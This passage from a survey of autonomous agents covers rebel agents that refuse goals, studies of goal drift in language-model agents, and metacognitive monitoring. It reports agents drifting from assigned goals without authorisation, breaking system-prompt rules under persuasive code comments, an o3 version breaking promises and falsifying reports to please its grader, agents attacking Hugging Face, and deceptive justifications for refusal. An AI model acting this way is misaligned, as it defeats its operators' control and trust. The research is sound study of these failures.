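Finally, an agent may see things that its user can't. *The Ideal Rebellion* (Boggs, Dannenhauer and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a robot helping someone carry a large package through a warehouse. The person is walking backwards, and only the robot can see the obstacle behind them. *R-HTN* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) cites experiments in which people controlling several drones often failed to reroute them around airspace that had unexpectedly become restricted. But the user may also know things that the agent doesn't, and agents that can depart from their assigned goals are harder to predict. Someone coordinating several drones, for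 example, needs to know where each one will be.

These considerations support telling the user about a problem at least as strongly as they support changing the goal. The warehouse robot only has to stop and give a warning. The case for revising a goal without permission is strongest when the agent can't reach anyone and waiting would do harm.

### Rebel agents

Aha and Coman (2017), in *The AI Rebellion*, define rebel agents as AI agents that can object to or reject goals and plans assigned to them, or challenge how others behave. They use "rebellion" broadly, for anything from reluctance to refusal, and they assume that the agent normally cooperates. In one of their examples, a project has a flaw that could endanger its users, so an engineer stops working on it until her supervisor delays the release.

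They classify rebellion by whether it is explicit or implicit, whether it concerns the agent's own behaviour or someone else's, and whether it is a reaction to a request or the agent's own initiative. A robot that rejects an order is reacting to a request about its own behaviour. Boggs and colleagues describe an earlier robot of this type that refused to walk off a ledge until a person promised to catch it. A robot that warns a colleague about a mistake is acting on its own initiative in response to someone else's behaviour.

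Aha and Coman list several reasons for rebellion, including safety, ethics and loyalty to a team. They also suggest that an agent could object to a task that doesn't use its strengths or teach it anything. This seems a much weaker reason, because a refusal on safety grounds protects someone, while a delivery robot that turned down such a task would help nobody unless another robot could do it better.

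*AI Rebel Agents*, a later article by Coman and Aha (2018), discusses an agent's ability to construct narratives that justify its rebellion, sincerely or deceptively. A deceptive justification would make refusal much harder to identify, because the user would not know the real reason and couldn't tell when it had stopped applying.

Boggs and colleagues tested when refusal helps, using simulated drones that spray herbicide on invasive plants. One operator sends five drones to targets on a 10-by-10 grid. The spray kills every plant within one square of the drone, including endangered ones, so a drone always objects if it sees an endangered plant too close to its target. It explains the problem and suggests other goals if it can find any. The operator can accept the objection or insist. If the operator insists, the drone can give way or still refuse. Both choices are random, with adjustable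 probabilities that let the researchers vary how often each side held firm.

When refusals prevailed more often, more endangered plants survived and the drones removed fewer invasive ones. The operator's insistence had more influence than the drones' persistence, which matters only after an operator has insisted. The percentages of endangered plants surviving and invasive plants removed each changed by about 60 points between an operator who never insisted and one who always did, but only by about 20 points between drones that always gave way and drones that never did.

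Whether refusal improved the mission depended on how the researchers scored it. Persistent drones did better when saving endangered plants counted twice as much as removing invasive ones, and worse when the weights were reversed. With equal weights, persistence made no difference. The right amount of refusal depends on what the mission is for, which is often what the agent and its operator disagree about. The experiment had only three runs per setting, and because the decisions were random, it doesn't show whether a drone could judge which orders to refuse.

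### Measuring goal drift

Unlike a rebel agent, which announces its disagreement, an agent that drifts may never notice that its goal has changed. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied drift by having language-model agents manage a simulated investment fund. The system prompt gives the agent a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. The agent can buy and sell stocks at each step, which represents a quarter. Some stocks serve the assigned goal and the others serve a competing goal, such as maximising profits.

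The pressure comes from messages, which include news of more successful competitors, complaints from investors and employees, and unrelated technical questions. Once the agent starts to drift, it also sees news articles praising its new strategy. None of the messages contains a direct instruction to change its goal, so an agent that gives in does so without authorization.

Let φ be the share of the available budget that the agent invests in stocks serving its assigned goal. The main drift score compares a run under pressure, φₑ, with a baseline run without pressure, φ_b:

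GD = max(0, φ_b − φₑ).

An agent that invests 80 percent of its budget correctly in the baseline run and 60 percent under pressure scores 0.2. A second score measures inaction, which means keeping stocks the agent should have sold. Because the scoring is based on trades, it doesn't depend on what the agent says about its goals.

Arike and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. When the system prompt simply stated the goal, all four models drifted over 30 steps. Their scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. A stronger prompt, which called the goal the agent's "one and only goal" and told it to ignore the other consideration, nearly eliminated the drift. Some of the original drift may therefore have come from how the models interpreted the goal. A fund manager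 whose investors complain about pollution could reasonably doubt that profit is all that matters, and the stronger prompt removes that doubt.

The agents had more trouble when they had to pursue profit until the fund met a target and then return to their main goal of low emissions. All the models drifted more the longer they had pursued profit. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases never scored above zero for drift in 240 runs, and it was only slightly slow to sell old stocks, even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes). The models were generally worse at selling old stocks than at choosing new ones.

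The distance back to the system prompt seems to explain only a small part of the drift, since most of it disappeared when the researchers replaced the profit phase with equally long filler. They then replaced the agent's earlier responses with random text, and drift increased with the number of these responses. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of their own past behaviour, though most of the correlations supporting this explanation were not statistically significant.

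### Newer models and inherited drift

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with models released in 2025, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. They used the stronger type of prompt and a score that can return to zero if the agent corrects itself. Under the original pressure, the newer models showed almost no drift over 30 steps.

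The researchers then had each model take over from GPT-4o mini, which had already drifted, and continue for ten steps. The goal in the system prompt hadn't changed, but Qwen3 and the standard version of Gemini usually continued the drift. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. Versions of Claude and Gemini that reason at length before answering usually identified the right goal but struggled to carry it out. This is close to the fresh-copy test for the delivery robot, because the same models kept to the goal when their history didn't include GPT-4o mini's mistakes. But all the takeovers used a single GPT-4o mini run, so the results don't show how often agents would inherit drift from other histories.

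Some of the apparent drift came from unclear instructions. When the prompt stated that the budget included stocks the fund already held, GPT-5 mini, whose results had been imperfect, followed the goal consistently. The clearer prompt made little difference to most of the other models.

In another test, the researchers made an authorised revision to the goal after 15 steps by editing the original system prompt, but did not announce the change. Qwen3 and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal, though they may not have noticed the edit. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* cites a benchmark in which agents with high overall success could still adapt slowly or recover poorly after a user changed the objective. A drift test would not detect a failure to adopt a new goal, because an agent that never departs from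 its first goal would score perfectly.

How often a model followed the system prompt over the user didn't predict how well it resisted drift. When a user message directly contradicted the system prompt, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini always followed the system prompt. Qwen3 followed it the next most often, although it frequently inherited drift. Gemini usually followed the user, although it had readily adopted the new goal when the system prompt changed.

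Menon and colleagues also tested agents in a simulated emergency room, where the assigned goal was to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. The agents were under pressure to treat the sickest first, as critical patients had a 20 percent chance of dying at each step. Most models kept to the assigned goal and recovered well after taking over from GPT-4o mini. But the score counts moving a dying uninsured patient to the front of the queue as drift. Many people would want the agent to refuse this goal, so a low drift score isn't always a good sign.

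Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) found in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* that drift depends on which values conflict. Their agents completed 12 programming tasks under a rule in the system prompt. In some runs, comments in the code contained arguments against the rule. For example, one rule required the agent to export user records with personal details intact, under an authorised agreement, while the comments contained appeals to protect privacy.

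GPT-5 mini almost never broke this rule without the comments and nearly always broke it with them. When a rule favoured speed over security, GPT-5 mini was breaking it in every run by the ninth task. It rarely drifted away from privacy or security, but Grok Code Fast 1, a model from xAI, sometimes gave up privacy under pressure to make the data more useful.

Some of the code comments said that the company's lawyers or security reviewers had prohibited what the rule required. An agent that believed them may have mistakenly thought that someone with authority had changed the rule. An attacker who could add comments to the code could exploit that mistake. The researchers counted an open refusal as neither obeying nor breaking the rule, which at least keeps refusal separate from drift.

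### Training toward the grader

An agent can also depart from its developers' intentions because of its training. In reinforcement learning, a grader, often automated, scores a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model may learn to do what people want or what it predicts the grader will reward, and the two look the same as long as the grader rewards what people want.

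In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model was following its grader by changing the model's beliefs. They trained two copies of the model on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded completing tasks at any cost and an OpenAI leadership that wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. If the first copy then put task completion ahead of honesty more often than the second did, the model was following the grader.

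The researchers applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but needed the tool to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
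| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had already broken its promise at close to the 87 percent rate before reading any documents, so reading them mainly made it honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. Results were similar in a test that tempted the model to falsify reports. Across 14 programming tests, the late version was also more likely to adopt whichever coding style it believed the grader preferred, though the increase was uncertain in some tests.

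These percentages come from intermediate versions of o3, not the model that OpenAI released, so they are weak evidence about finished products. But the method changes the model's beliefs about the grader while keeping the task the same, so it gives much better evidence of motive than the model's own explanation. The result also makes the drift experiments harder to interpret, since an agent might keep to its goal in a test because it believes the test rewards doing so. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an inquiry by researchers from METR and Redwood Research, found that these agents mainly wanted to learn how a test scored them, rather than to steal its answers.

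### Safeguards on goal change

Stating the goal more firmly has the most direct experimental support as a way to reduce drift. In Arike and colleagues' test, it nearly eliminated drift under simple pressure, but agents with the stronger prompt still drifted when they had to return to an earlier goal. A firmer statement also can't correct a goal that was wrong to begin with.

Both fund experiments tested stating the goal more clearly at the start, not repeating it during the task. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) recommends reminding agents of the goal as they work. Reminders make particular sense for agents that summarize their own history to save space, because the summary may leave out a safety rule that hasn't come up recently (*The Horizon Gap*, 2026). But *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) found no benchmark in the research it reviewed that measures whether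 periodic reassessment preserves an agent's objective over hours or days.

Asking before changing a goal keeps the decision with the user. In the herbicide experiment, the operator's answers affected the outcome more than the drones' persistence did, but the drones could still ignore the operator. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues cite a proposal that would rule this out by requiring a disobedient agent to explain itself, have a defensible reason and let the user overrule it.

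Asking works when an agent deliberately revises or refuses a goal, but an agent that drifts without noticing won't know to ask. Questioning it about its goal may not help either. In the 2025 experiment, models that drifted more were also more likely to state the wrong goal, but some of the newer models stated the right goal while failing to follow it. A separate supervisor could instead monitor the agent's actions. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes training a supervisor to detect and correct drift, and explains that this is difficult because drift develops gradually, through steps that each seem plausible.

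Fixed limits apply even when an agent doesn't notice that its goal has changed. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues define each limit as a function δ that returns true for any forbidden state. Before each action, the agent uses δ to check its current state and the state it expects to reach. In their experiment, five drones are supposed to fly to assigned places on a 20-by-20 grid and avoid hazard zones that may move. Adaptive drones go around a zone, nonadaptive drones stop and wait for a new command, and compliant drones fly straight through.

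| Type of drone | Goals reached, out of 5 | Violations per run |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 4 to 4.5 | 0 |
| Nonadaptive | 2 to 2.5 | 0 |
| Compliant | 2 to 3 | 4 to 6 |

The adaptive drones therefore kept more of their assigned goals than the obedient ones. This is partly because each drone had 38 energy points and used 20 for every move into, out of or within a hazard zone, so it didn't have enough energy for two such moves. The absence of violations is also largely a result of the design, because zones never appeared on top of a drone and there was always a way around them. If two limits conflict, the agent currently chooses between them arbitrarily.

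These limits apply to states and actions, not to the creation of goals. A designer could use the same function to reject any new goal whose plan passes through a forbidden state, but the experiment didn't test this. ARTUE limits goal creation more crudely, since it can form only the goals its experts' rules allow.

It matters whether software enforces a language-model agent's limits. In Saebo and colleagues' experiment, the system prompt set fixed limits, and the agents broke them under pressure. The researchers detected most violations with a simple search of the code, for example for the setting that removes personal details. Running the same search before the changes took effect could have blocked them, regardless of what the agent had read in the comments. The search worked only because each rule concerned a specific choice that a program could recognise. A goal like "act in the investors'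 interests" is harder to check.

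## Monitoring and repairing one's own reasoning

Fixed limits check an agent's intended actions but not the reasoning behind them. A meta-level can examine that reasoning and try to repair it, but it must first distinguish a fault in the reasoning from a change in the agent's environment.

In *Self Monitoring Goal Driven Autonomy Agents*, Dannenhauer distinguishes anomalies in the world from anomalies in an agent's own cognitive processes. The delivery robot encounters the first kind when it finds a door unexpectedly locked, and the second when its planner returns nothing and its memory lacks the plan it should now contain. To detect an anomaly in its own reasoning, an agent needs a record of that reasoning and a model of how it should go.

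### MIDCA's model of its own reasoning

MIDCA, the architecture from the arsonist and mortar experiments, has both. Cox and colleagues give its self-model the same form as a planner's model of the world. The planner's model is Σ = (S, A, γ), where γ gives the state that follows an action. The self-model is Ω = (Sᴹ, Aᴹ, ω), where Sᴹ is the set of possible mental states, Aᴹ is the set of mental actions, and ω gives the mental state that follows a mental action. A mental state is a vector of seven items. The table shows what they might contain if the delivery robot ran on MIDCA and had just failed to get through the fire door.

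| Item | Contents for the delivery robot |
|---|---|
| Current goal | The parcel is in room 2 |
| Goal agenda | Deliver the parcel, keep the battery charged |
| Current plan | put(parcel, room2) |
| Model of the world | Robot in the mail room with the parcel on board |
| Discrepancies | The robot should be in room 2 |
| Explanations | None yet |
| Last action in the world | move(mail, room2) |

There are eight mental actions: Perceive, Detect Discrepancies, Explain, Insert Goal, Evaluate, Intend, Plan and Act. Each reads or updates some of the seven items. Intend, for example, commits the agent to a goal from the agenda, and Evaluate checks whether the agent has achieved its current goal. The trace lists mental states and mental actions in alternation:

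τ = ⟨s₀, a₁, s₁, a₂, s₂, …, aₙ, sₙ⟩.

A metacognitive expectation is a triple (state before, mental action, state after) that says what memory should contain before and after one step of reasoning. Two examples matter here:

- (a current goal, Plan, a plan): if the agent has a current goal when it starts planning, it should have a plan when it finishes.
- (a discrepancy, Explain, an explanation): if the agent has noticed a discrepancy and tries to explain it, it should then have an explanation.

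The meta-level compares such triples with the trace. If the trace matches the first two parts of a triple but not the third, that step of reasoning has failed. The meta-level then looks for a cause, forms a goal to remove it, makes a plan and carries it out, much as the object level does with problems in the world.

### The gardener that killed the wrong plant

Cox and colleagues illustrate the whole process with an agent that looks after a garden, in the same simulated world that Boggs and colleagues used to test refusals. The agent has to remove invasive plants from squares (3,2) and (2,5) and preserve a native plant at (3,3). The herbicide kills plants in the sprayed square and all adjacent squares, but the agent's model includes only the effect on the sprayed square. The agent goes to (3,2), sprays, and kills the native plant at (3,3).

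1. The agent expected the native plant to survive and observes that it hasn't. This is an ordinary discrepancy about the garden.
2. The agent tries to explain the death and fails. The trace now contains a discrepancy before Explain but no explanation after it, which violates a metacognitive expectation.
3. The meta-level searches a library of patterns that explain failures of reasoning. One of them fits. It attributes the missing explanation to three conditions: the agent sprayed, no other agent was nearby, and the agent's knowledge of spraying is incomplete.
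4. The meta-level forms a goal to remove the last of these conditions by learning a better model of spraying.
5. A standard planner returns a plan with one step, which is to run a learning program.
6. The program, called FOIL, looks for a logical rule that fits the examples from the agent's failed plans. If a plant died directly north of the target, the rule is that spraying a square has the same effect on the square to its north a moment later. MIDCA adds this effect to its model of spraying.

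The rule in this example covers only one direction, so the agent may have to make several mistakes before its model is complete. It can then plan around the problem, sometimes by spraying the square on the far side of an invasive plant. It can't do this at (3,2) because the far side is outside the garden.

If the agent had seen another gardener spraying the native plant, it could have explained the plant's death and formed a goal to stop the gardener. The meta-level would then not have needed to change the model of spraying.

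The pattern in step 3 already includes native plants and the spray action, so most of the diagnosis was in the library before the agent made its mistake. But the agent learned the new effect from its own experience.

### What the gardening experiment can show

Cox and colleagues compared this agent with a standard planning agent on a 10-by-10 grid, with all the plants inside a central area of 36 squares. They ran two experiments, one with a 75:25 ratio of native to invasive plants and one with 60:40. Each experiment had 2,000 trials, with 100 random gardens for each number of goals from 1 to 20.

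The learning agent achieved a larger share of its goals in both experiments. In the 20-goal problems with the 75:25 ratio, its median score was significantly higher and its results varied much less. The difference between the agents was smaller with the 60:40 ratio, because fewer native plants happened to be next to invasive ones. Neither agent could achieve every goal, since some invasive plants, like the one at (3,2), can't be killed without killing a native plant too.

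These results don't show how much metacognition contributed. The learning agent monitored its own reasoning, learned from its mistakes and could reject goals that would harm native plants. The standard agent did none of these things. It tried to remove every invasive plant and never corrected its model, so almost any agent that could learn about herbicide should have beaten it.

A more informative baseline would be an agent that runs the same learning program whenever a native plant dies, without keeping a trace or checking whether it can explain the death. Cox and colleagues call a comparison between learning with and without metacognition "problematic" because they consider deliberate learning in pursuit of an explicit goal to be metacognitive itself, and they leave the question to future research. But the simpler agent would not need to deliberate, so the comparison would still show whether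 a failed explanation triggers learning better than a plant's death does. The comparison would be most informative in a garden with several gardeners, where the simpler agent might conclude that its own spray had killed plants that another gardener killed.

### Replacing a planner

MIDCA's developers had tried a more direct repair in 2016. The agent's planner failed to return a plan, which violated the expectation that planning leaves a plan in memory. The meta-level formed a goal to remove the planner's faulty behaviour, and its one-step plan replaced the planner with another. This version did not look for an explanation of the failure before forming the goal. Dannenhauer describes the results as preliminary.

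In the mortar experiment, the agent also failed to find a plan, but the meta-level kept the planner and changed the goal to a tower without mortar. Planning can fail because the planner is too weak, because the goal is impossible, or because the agent's model lacks an action the agent could use. Switching planners doesn't help if the goal requires mortar and there is none, and weakening the goal gives up part of it unnecessarily if another planner could have achieved all of it. The meta-level therefore has to find the cause of the failure to choose the right repair.

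### How Meta-AQUA explained its own mistakes

Meta-AQUA, the program that explains events in stories, was an earlier attempt at this kind of diagnosis. Cox and Ram (1999), in *Introspective multistrategy learning*, first classify the symptoms of failure by whether the program had an expectation and whether anything happened.

| | The program had an expectation | The program had no expectation |
|---|---|---|
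| Something happened | Contradiction, or unexpected success if the program expected to fail | Impasse if it had tried to form one, surprise if it had not |
| Nothing happened | False expectation | Nothing to learn from |

They then list possible causes. The program's knowledge, goals, reasoning methods or input may be missing or wrong. The program may also have the right item but fail to select it, as when someone knows a fact but can't recall it. Diagnosis means tracing a symptom to one or more of these causes.

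In one story that Meta-AQUA reads, a police dog barks at a vase. Meta-AQUA believes that dogs bark only at animate things and that they bark when they feel threatened, so it guesses that the vase somehow threatened the dog. Meta-AQUA later reads that the dog barks when it detects marijuana. This contradicts the guess, so Meta-AQUA stops reading and examines the trace of its reasoning.

It retrieves a pattern for cases in which the reasoner meets something new and explains it with the wrong piece of old knowledge. The pattern identifies three faults. Meta-AQUA had no explanation involving drugs, it recalled the threat explanation in a situation where that didn't apply, and its definition of barking was too narrow. It forms goals to correct the definition and to keep the two explanations apart, and a planner then arranges its learning methods in this order:

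1. Broaden the definition of barking, so that dogs can bark at any physical object.
2. Generalise the new explanation from this dog and this vase to dogs and containers.
3. Store the general explanation in memory.
4. Adjust the conditions for recalling the two explanations, so that each comes up in the right situations.

The order matters because the later steps use the definition of barking. If Meta-AQUA stored the explanation first and then changed the definition, the conditions for recalling the explanation would be out of date. After learning in the right order, Meta-AQUA read a story in which a police dog barked at a refrigerator. It did not flag the barking as anomalous, and it predicted that the refrigerator contained drugs before the story mentioned them.

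In another story, the dog barks at a rug. Meta-AQUA has stored its new explanation under dogs barking at containers, and a rug isn't a container, so it doesn't retrieve the explanation. When the story reveals that the dog detected drugs under the rug, Meta-AQUA can't determine at first whether it lacked this explanation or failed to retrieve it. It assumes that the explanation is new and sets a goal of learning it. While storing the explanation, it finds the earlier one, so it replaces the goal of acquiring knowledge with one of reorganising what it has. It merges the two explanations and stores the result under dogs barking at possible hiding places.

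To test the value of learning goals, Cox and Ram had a program generate six random sequences of stories, 166 stories in all. Three versions of Meta-AQUA read each sequence, starting from the same knowledge. The first formed learning goals and planned the order of its learning methods. The second diagnosed its failures in the same way, but assigned a method to each fault and ran the methods in random order. The third did not learn. Each version earned one point for asking a question about an odd or interesting event, another for giving any answer, and a third if the researchers judged the answer correct. The table also shows the fourth sequence, in which the learning methods interfered with one another most often.

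| Version | Average score | Correct answers, fourth sequence | Attempts to learn, fourth sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning goals, planned order | 93.67 | 25 | 8 |
| No learning goals, random order | 76.00 | 7 | 26 |
| No learning | 46.67 | 1 | 0 |

The version with learning goals scored highest in every sequence, though its lead over the random-order version ranged from 4 to 37 points. On one story, the random-order version did worse than the version that hadn't learned.

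This comparison is better controlled than the gardening experiment, because both learning versions could draw on the same methods. But both versions examined a trace to diagnose their failures, so the results don't show how much the diagnosis helped. Cox and Ram leave a test without diagnosis to later research. Random order is also a weak baseline, because a programmer who had noticed the interference might have chosen a fixed order that worked nearly as well.

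Meta-AQUA diagnosed only missing, wrong or badly organised knowledge, although the theory also lists faults in goals, reasoning methods and input. It also didn't check whether its repairs had worked. Cox and Ram acknowledge that keeping traces and diagnosing failures takes considerable computation, and suggest reserving the full process for systems whose learning methods can interfere with one another.

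### The Metacognitive Loop

Meta-AQUA needs detailed knowledge about how reasoning can fail. The Metacognitive Loop relies on a simpler idea, that an agent may do better just by recognising that something is wrong. Anderson and Perlis, in *Logic, Self-awareness and Self-improvement*, present it as a response to brittleness. Schmill, Josyula and colleagues (2007), in *Ontologies for reasoning about failures in AI systems*, use this word for the tendency of AI systems to perform badly, or fail beyond recovery, in situations that nobody anticipated. The loop has three steps:

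1. Note that an expectation has failed.
2. Assess what might be wrong and what the options are.
3. Guide one of the options into action.

*The metacognitive loop I* (Anderson, Oates and colleagues, 2006) gives two examples of systems that lacked such a loop. A robot vehicle in a race ran into a fence it couldn't see and kept trying to drive forward until people shut it down to save its motors. A satellite turned to look at a distant star, pointing its antenna away from Earth. Its operators had forgotten to include a command to turn back, and it could no longer receive one. A general expectation of moving forward, or of hearing from Earth regularly, would have been enough for each system to detect that something was wrong, without knowing about fences or forgotten commands in advance.

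Anderson and colleagues argue that monitoring oneself is also more practical than monitoring the world. The world is too large to model completely, and an agent can't know in advance which parts of it will matter. The agent is much smaller, and its designers know how to measure its performance. It can usually ignore changes in the world that don't affect that performance. However, self-monitoring misses new opportunities. If a better route opens in a part of the building the delivery robot never visits, its performance stays the same, so it doesn't notice the route.

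Anderson and colleagues also used the loop in a program that controls trains in response to spoken or typed requests. If a user asks for "the Boston train" and the program sends the wrong one, the user may say no and repeat the request. The original program would send the same train again. The improved program treats the repetition as a sign that it misunderstood which train the user meant, and picks a different one. If there is no other train in Boston, it asks for the train's name.

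A later version of the loop is meant to work with any system. In *Toward an Integrated Metacognitive Architecture*, Cox, Oates and Perlis (2011) describe it as a module attached to a host, such as a robot. The host supplies its sensor readings and its expectations, for example that it will reach a location within ten seconds. The module links three networks of general concepts, one each for signs of trouble, types of failure and possible responses. It calculates how probable each type of failure is, given the signs, and picks the response with the highest expected value.

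Suppose the robot hasn't arrived after ten seconds, and the module calculates a 70 percent probability of an obstacle and a 30 percent probability of a faulty position sensor. Fixing the problem earns 10 points. Trying another route loses 2 points and works only if there is an obstacle, so its expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 2 = 5. Recalibrating the sensor loses 1 point and works only if the sensor is faulty, so its expected value is 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2. Calling a person loses 6 points and always works, so its expected value is 10 − 6 = 4. The robot therefore tries another route. If a person were close by and the penalty for calling them were only 4 points, the robot would call them instead.

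If the first response fails, the version described in *Toward Domain-Neutral Human-Level Metacognition* can try another, revise its diagnosis, give up or ask for help. In *The Metacognitive Loop*, Haidarian, Dinalankara and colleagues argue that an intelligent system needs only a finite set of such strategies. This claim is more plausible if the set includes asking for help, which can deal with almost any problem. But help isn't always available, for example to a satellite that has lost contact with Earth.

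### Learners in a changed world

Anderson and colleagues tested the loop on Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning. The learner keeps a number Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s, which estimates the reward it can eventually collect by taking that action. After each action, it receives a reward r, reaches a new state s′ and updates the estimate. With the settings in the experiment, the update was

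Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + 0.5 [r + 0.9 max_b Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a)].

The learner moved around an 8-by-8 grid with a reward in each of two opposite corners. It usually took the action with the highest estimated value, but made a random move 5 percent of the time to keep exploring. After 10,000 turns, the researchers abruptly changed the rewards. In the mildest case, rewards of 19 and 21 swapped places. In the most severe, a reward of 10 and a penalty of 10 swapped places, so the learner had to head for the corner it had learned to avoid. The researchers tested 22 different changes, and each learner faced every one 20 times.

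An ordinary Q-learner adapts to such changes eventually, but the bigger the change, the worse it did afterwards (a correlation of −0.85). The researchers added several monitoring rules:

- The simple rule discards everything the learner has learned after three unexpected rewards in a row.
- The sensitive rule also counts long waits for a reward and a fall in average reward. It discards everything after three anomalies of any type.
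- Two exploration rules use the same three-anomaly trigger, but raise the share of random moves to 80 percent instead of discarding anything. One keeps it there for 2,000 turns, and the other lowers it gradually over the same period.
- The sophisticated rule rates the seriousness of each anomaly from 1 to 4. If three anomalies add up to more than 7, it discards everything. Otherwise it increases exploration for a while, by an amount that depends on the total. It then waits 2,000 turns before it responds to anything else.

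The table shows average reward after the change as a fraction of the best possible. A dash means that the researchers give no figure.

| Rule | All 10,000 turns after the change | Last 2,000 turns |
|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | 0.530 | 0.60 |
| Simple | 0.545 | – |
| Sensitive | 0.546 | 0.64 |
| Steady exploration | 0.510 | 0.70 |
| Gradually reduced exploration | 0.526 | 0.66 |
| Sophisticated | 0.567 | – |

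The sophisticated rule improved the average by only about 7 percent. Monitoring helped much more after severe changes. After mild ones, the simple rule did slightly worse than no monitoring, because it threw away knowledge that was still nearly right. The sensitive rule sometimes discarded three or four sets of estimates in one run, although the rewards had changed only once.

The ranking also depends on how long the world then stays the same. Steady exploration had the lowest average over all 10,000 turns because the learner spent 2,000 of them moving mostly at random. But by the end it was doing much better than the learner without monitoring, so it might have had the higher average in a longer test.

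Anderson and colleagues give a condition for when monitoring improves performance, leaving aside the computation it uses. If F is the number of false alarms, I the average cost of each, D the number of real changes detected and V the average value of responding to each, monitoring helps when

D × V > F × I.

Suppose a monitor gains 100 points for each real change it detects and loses 30 points for each false alarm. If it detects 4 real changes and raises 10 false alarms, it gains 400 points and loses 300. If the world changed half as often, the same monitor would gain 200 and still lose 300, so the agent would be better off without it. A more sensitive monitor detects more real changes but also raises more false alarms, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how often real changes occur.

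Cox, Oates and Perlis later wrote that this use of the loop was not strictly metacognitive, because it monitored and controlled the learner's behaviour rather than its beliefs. The rules do control learning, but they monitor reward. The experiment is therefore evidence that monitoring performance helps, but much weaker evidence about monitoring a chain of reasoning. The case for such monitoring may be stronger for agents that have stopped learning. An ordinary Q-learner eventually adapts without help, while an agent with a fixed policy will keep failing until something prompts it to change.

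### Faults that a monitor can miss

A metacognitive expectation like MIDCA's checks that a step of reasoning produced a result, but not that the result is good. If the gardening agent had wrongly blamed frost for the dead plant, its memory would have contained an explanation, the expectation would have held, and the agent would have gone on killing native plants. Similarly, the robot that keeps driving at a locked door gets a plan every time it asks for one. Each triple covers a single mental action, so none shows that the plans are identical. The trace contains this information, but to detect the repetition, someone has to write an expectation that compares several steps.

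The self-model also limits which faults an agent can represent. MIDCA's seven items don't include how long a step took or how confident the agent was in the result. In 2011, Cox, Oates and Perlis wrote that neither Meta-AQUA nor the Metacognitive Loop had an explicit model of self. Neither system could identify the kinds of task it was good at, and neither had a sense of confidence to indicate whether it was nearing an answer. MIDCA's later self-model describes how its reasoning proceeds but still doesn't record which tasks the agent does well.

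A monitor can also share the fault it is supposed to detect. The learner in the grid avoids a corner where it once received a penalty. If that penalty becomes a reward, the learner rarely returns to discover the change, and its monitor can miss it too because it relies on the learner's experience. This is why the sophisticated rule sometimes did worse than the sensitive one after severe changes, which it underestimated, so it kept knowledge it should have discarded. Anderson and colleagues suggest forcing the learner to visit particular states after an anomaly to give the monitor evidence the learner would not otherwise collect.

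MIDCA's meta-level has a similar weakness because it reads about discrepancies in a trace that the object level writes. If the gardening agent's camera doesn't register that the native plant has died, the agent records no discrepancy and has nothing to explain, so every step of its reasoning looks normal. A separate module doesn't solve the problem if it gets all its information from the part of the agent that is at fault.

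Finally, people have to supply most of the expectations. In the Metacognitive Loop they come with the host system, and in MIDCA they come from ω, which describes what each mental action should do to the agent's memory. Writing these descriptions is manageable for eight mental actions with clear results. In 2016, MIDCA's developers still left it to future work to determine which expectations the meta-level needs and how it could obtain them. An agent could learn from its own traces what its reasoning normally looks like, but it would also learn to treat its habitual mistakes as normal.

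## When thinking about thinking is worth its cost

A monitor can detect real faults and still leave an agent worse off, because monitoring takes time and computation that the agent could use for its task. Anderson and colleagues' condition for useful monitoring doesn't account for this. Metareasoning means deciding what to think about, by which method and for how long. In 1991, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald described how to treat these decisions like any others. A computation is an action that uses resources, and the agent should perform it only if the expected benefit is greater than the value of those resources.

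### The value of a computation

Thinking is useful when it leads to a better choice. For a computation c, the value is

VOC(c) = E[maxₐ E(U(a) | result of c)] − maxₐ E(U(a)) − cost(c),

where U(a) is the worth of action a and E is an average over what the agent considers possible. This is the expected worth of the best action after the computation, minus the worth of the best action now, minus the cost of computing.

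Suppose the delivery robot can do its afternoon round in two orders. Order A delivers 10 parcels. Order B delivers 16 if the robot reaches the goods lift before it closes and none if it doesn't, and the robot considers these equally likely. B delivers 8 on average, so without further thought the robot chooses A. It could first simulate B in detail to find out whether it would reach the lift. Half the time it would then choose B and deliver 16 parcels, and otherwise it would choose A and deliver 10. That averages 13, which is 3 more than choosing A without simulating. If the time spent simulating loses the robot two deliveries, it still gains one on average. If it would lose four, the robot should start A immediately.

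Now suppose B would deliver either 4 parcels or 9. The robot would choose A whatever the simulation showed, so even a very fast simulation would waste time. The robot is still uncertain about B, but reducing that uncertainty is useful only if it could change the robot's choice.

The same calculation applies to gathering information. For example, asking for a recipient's location at the front desk is worthwhile only if it saves more time on average than it takes.

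### Tests that are worthless alone

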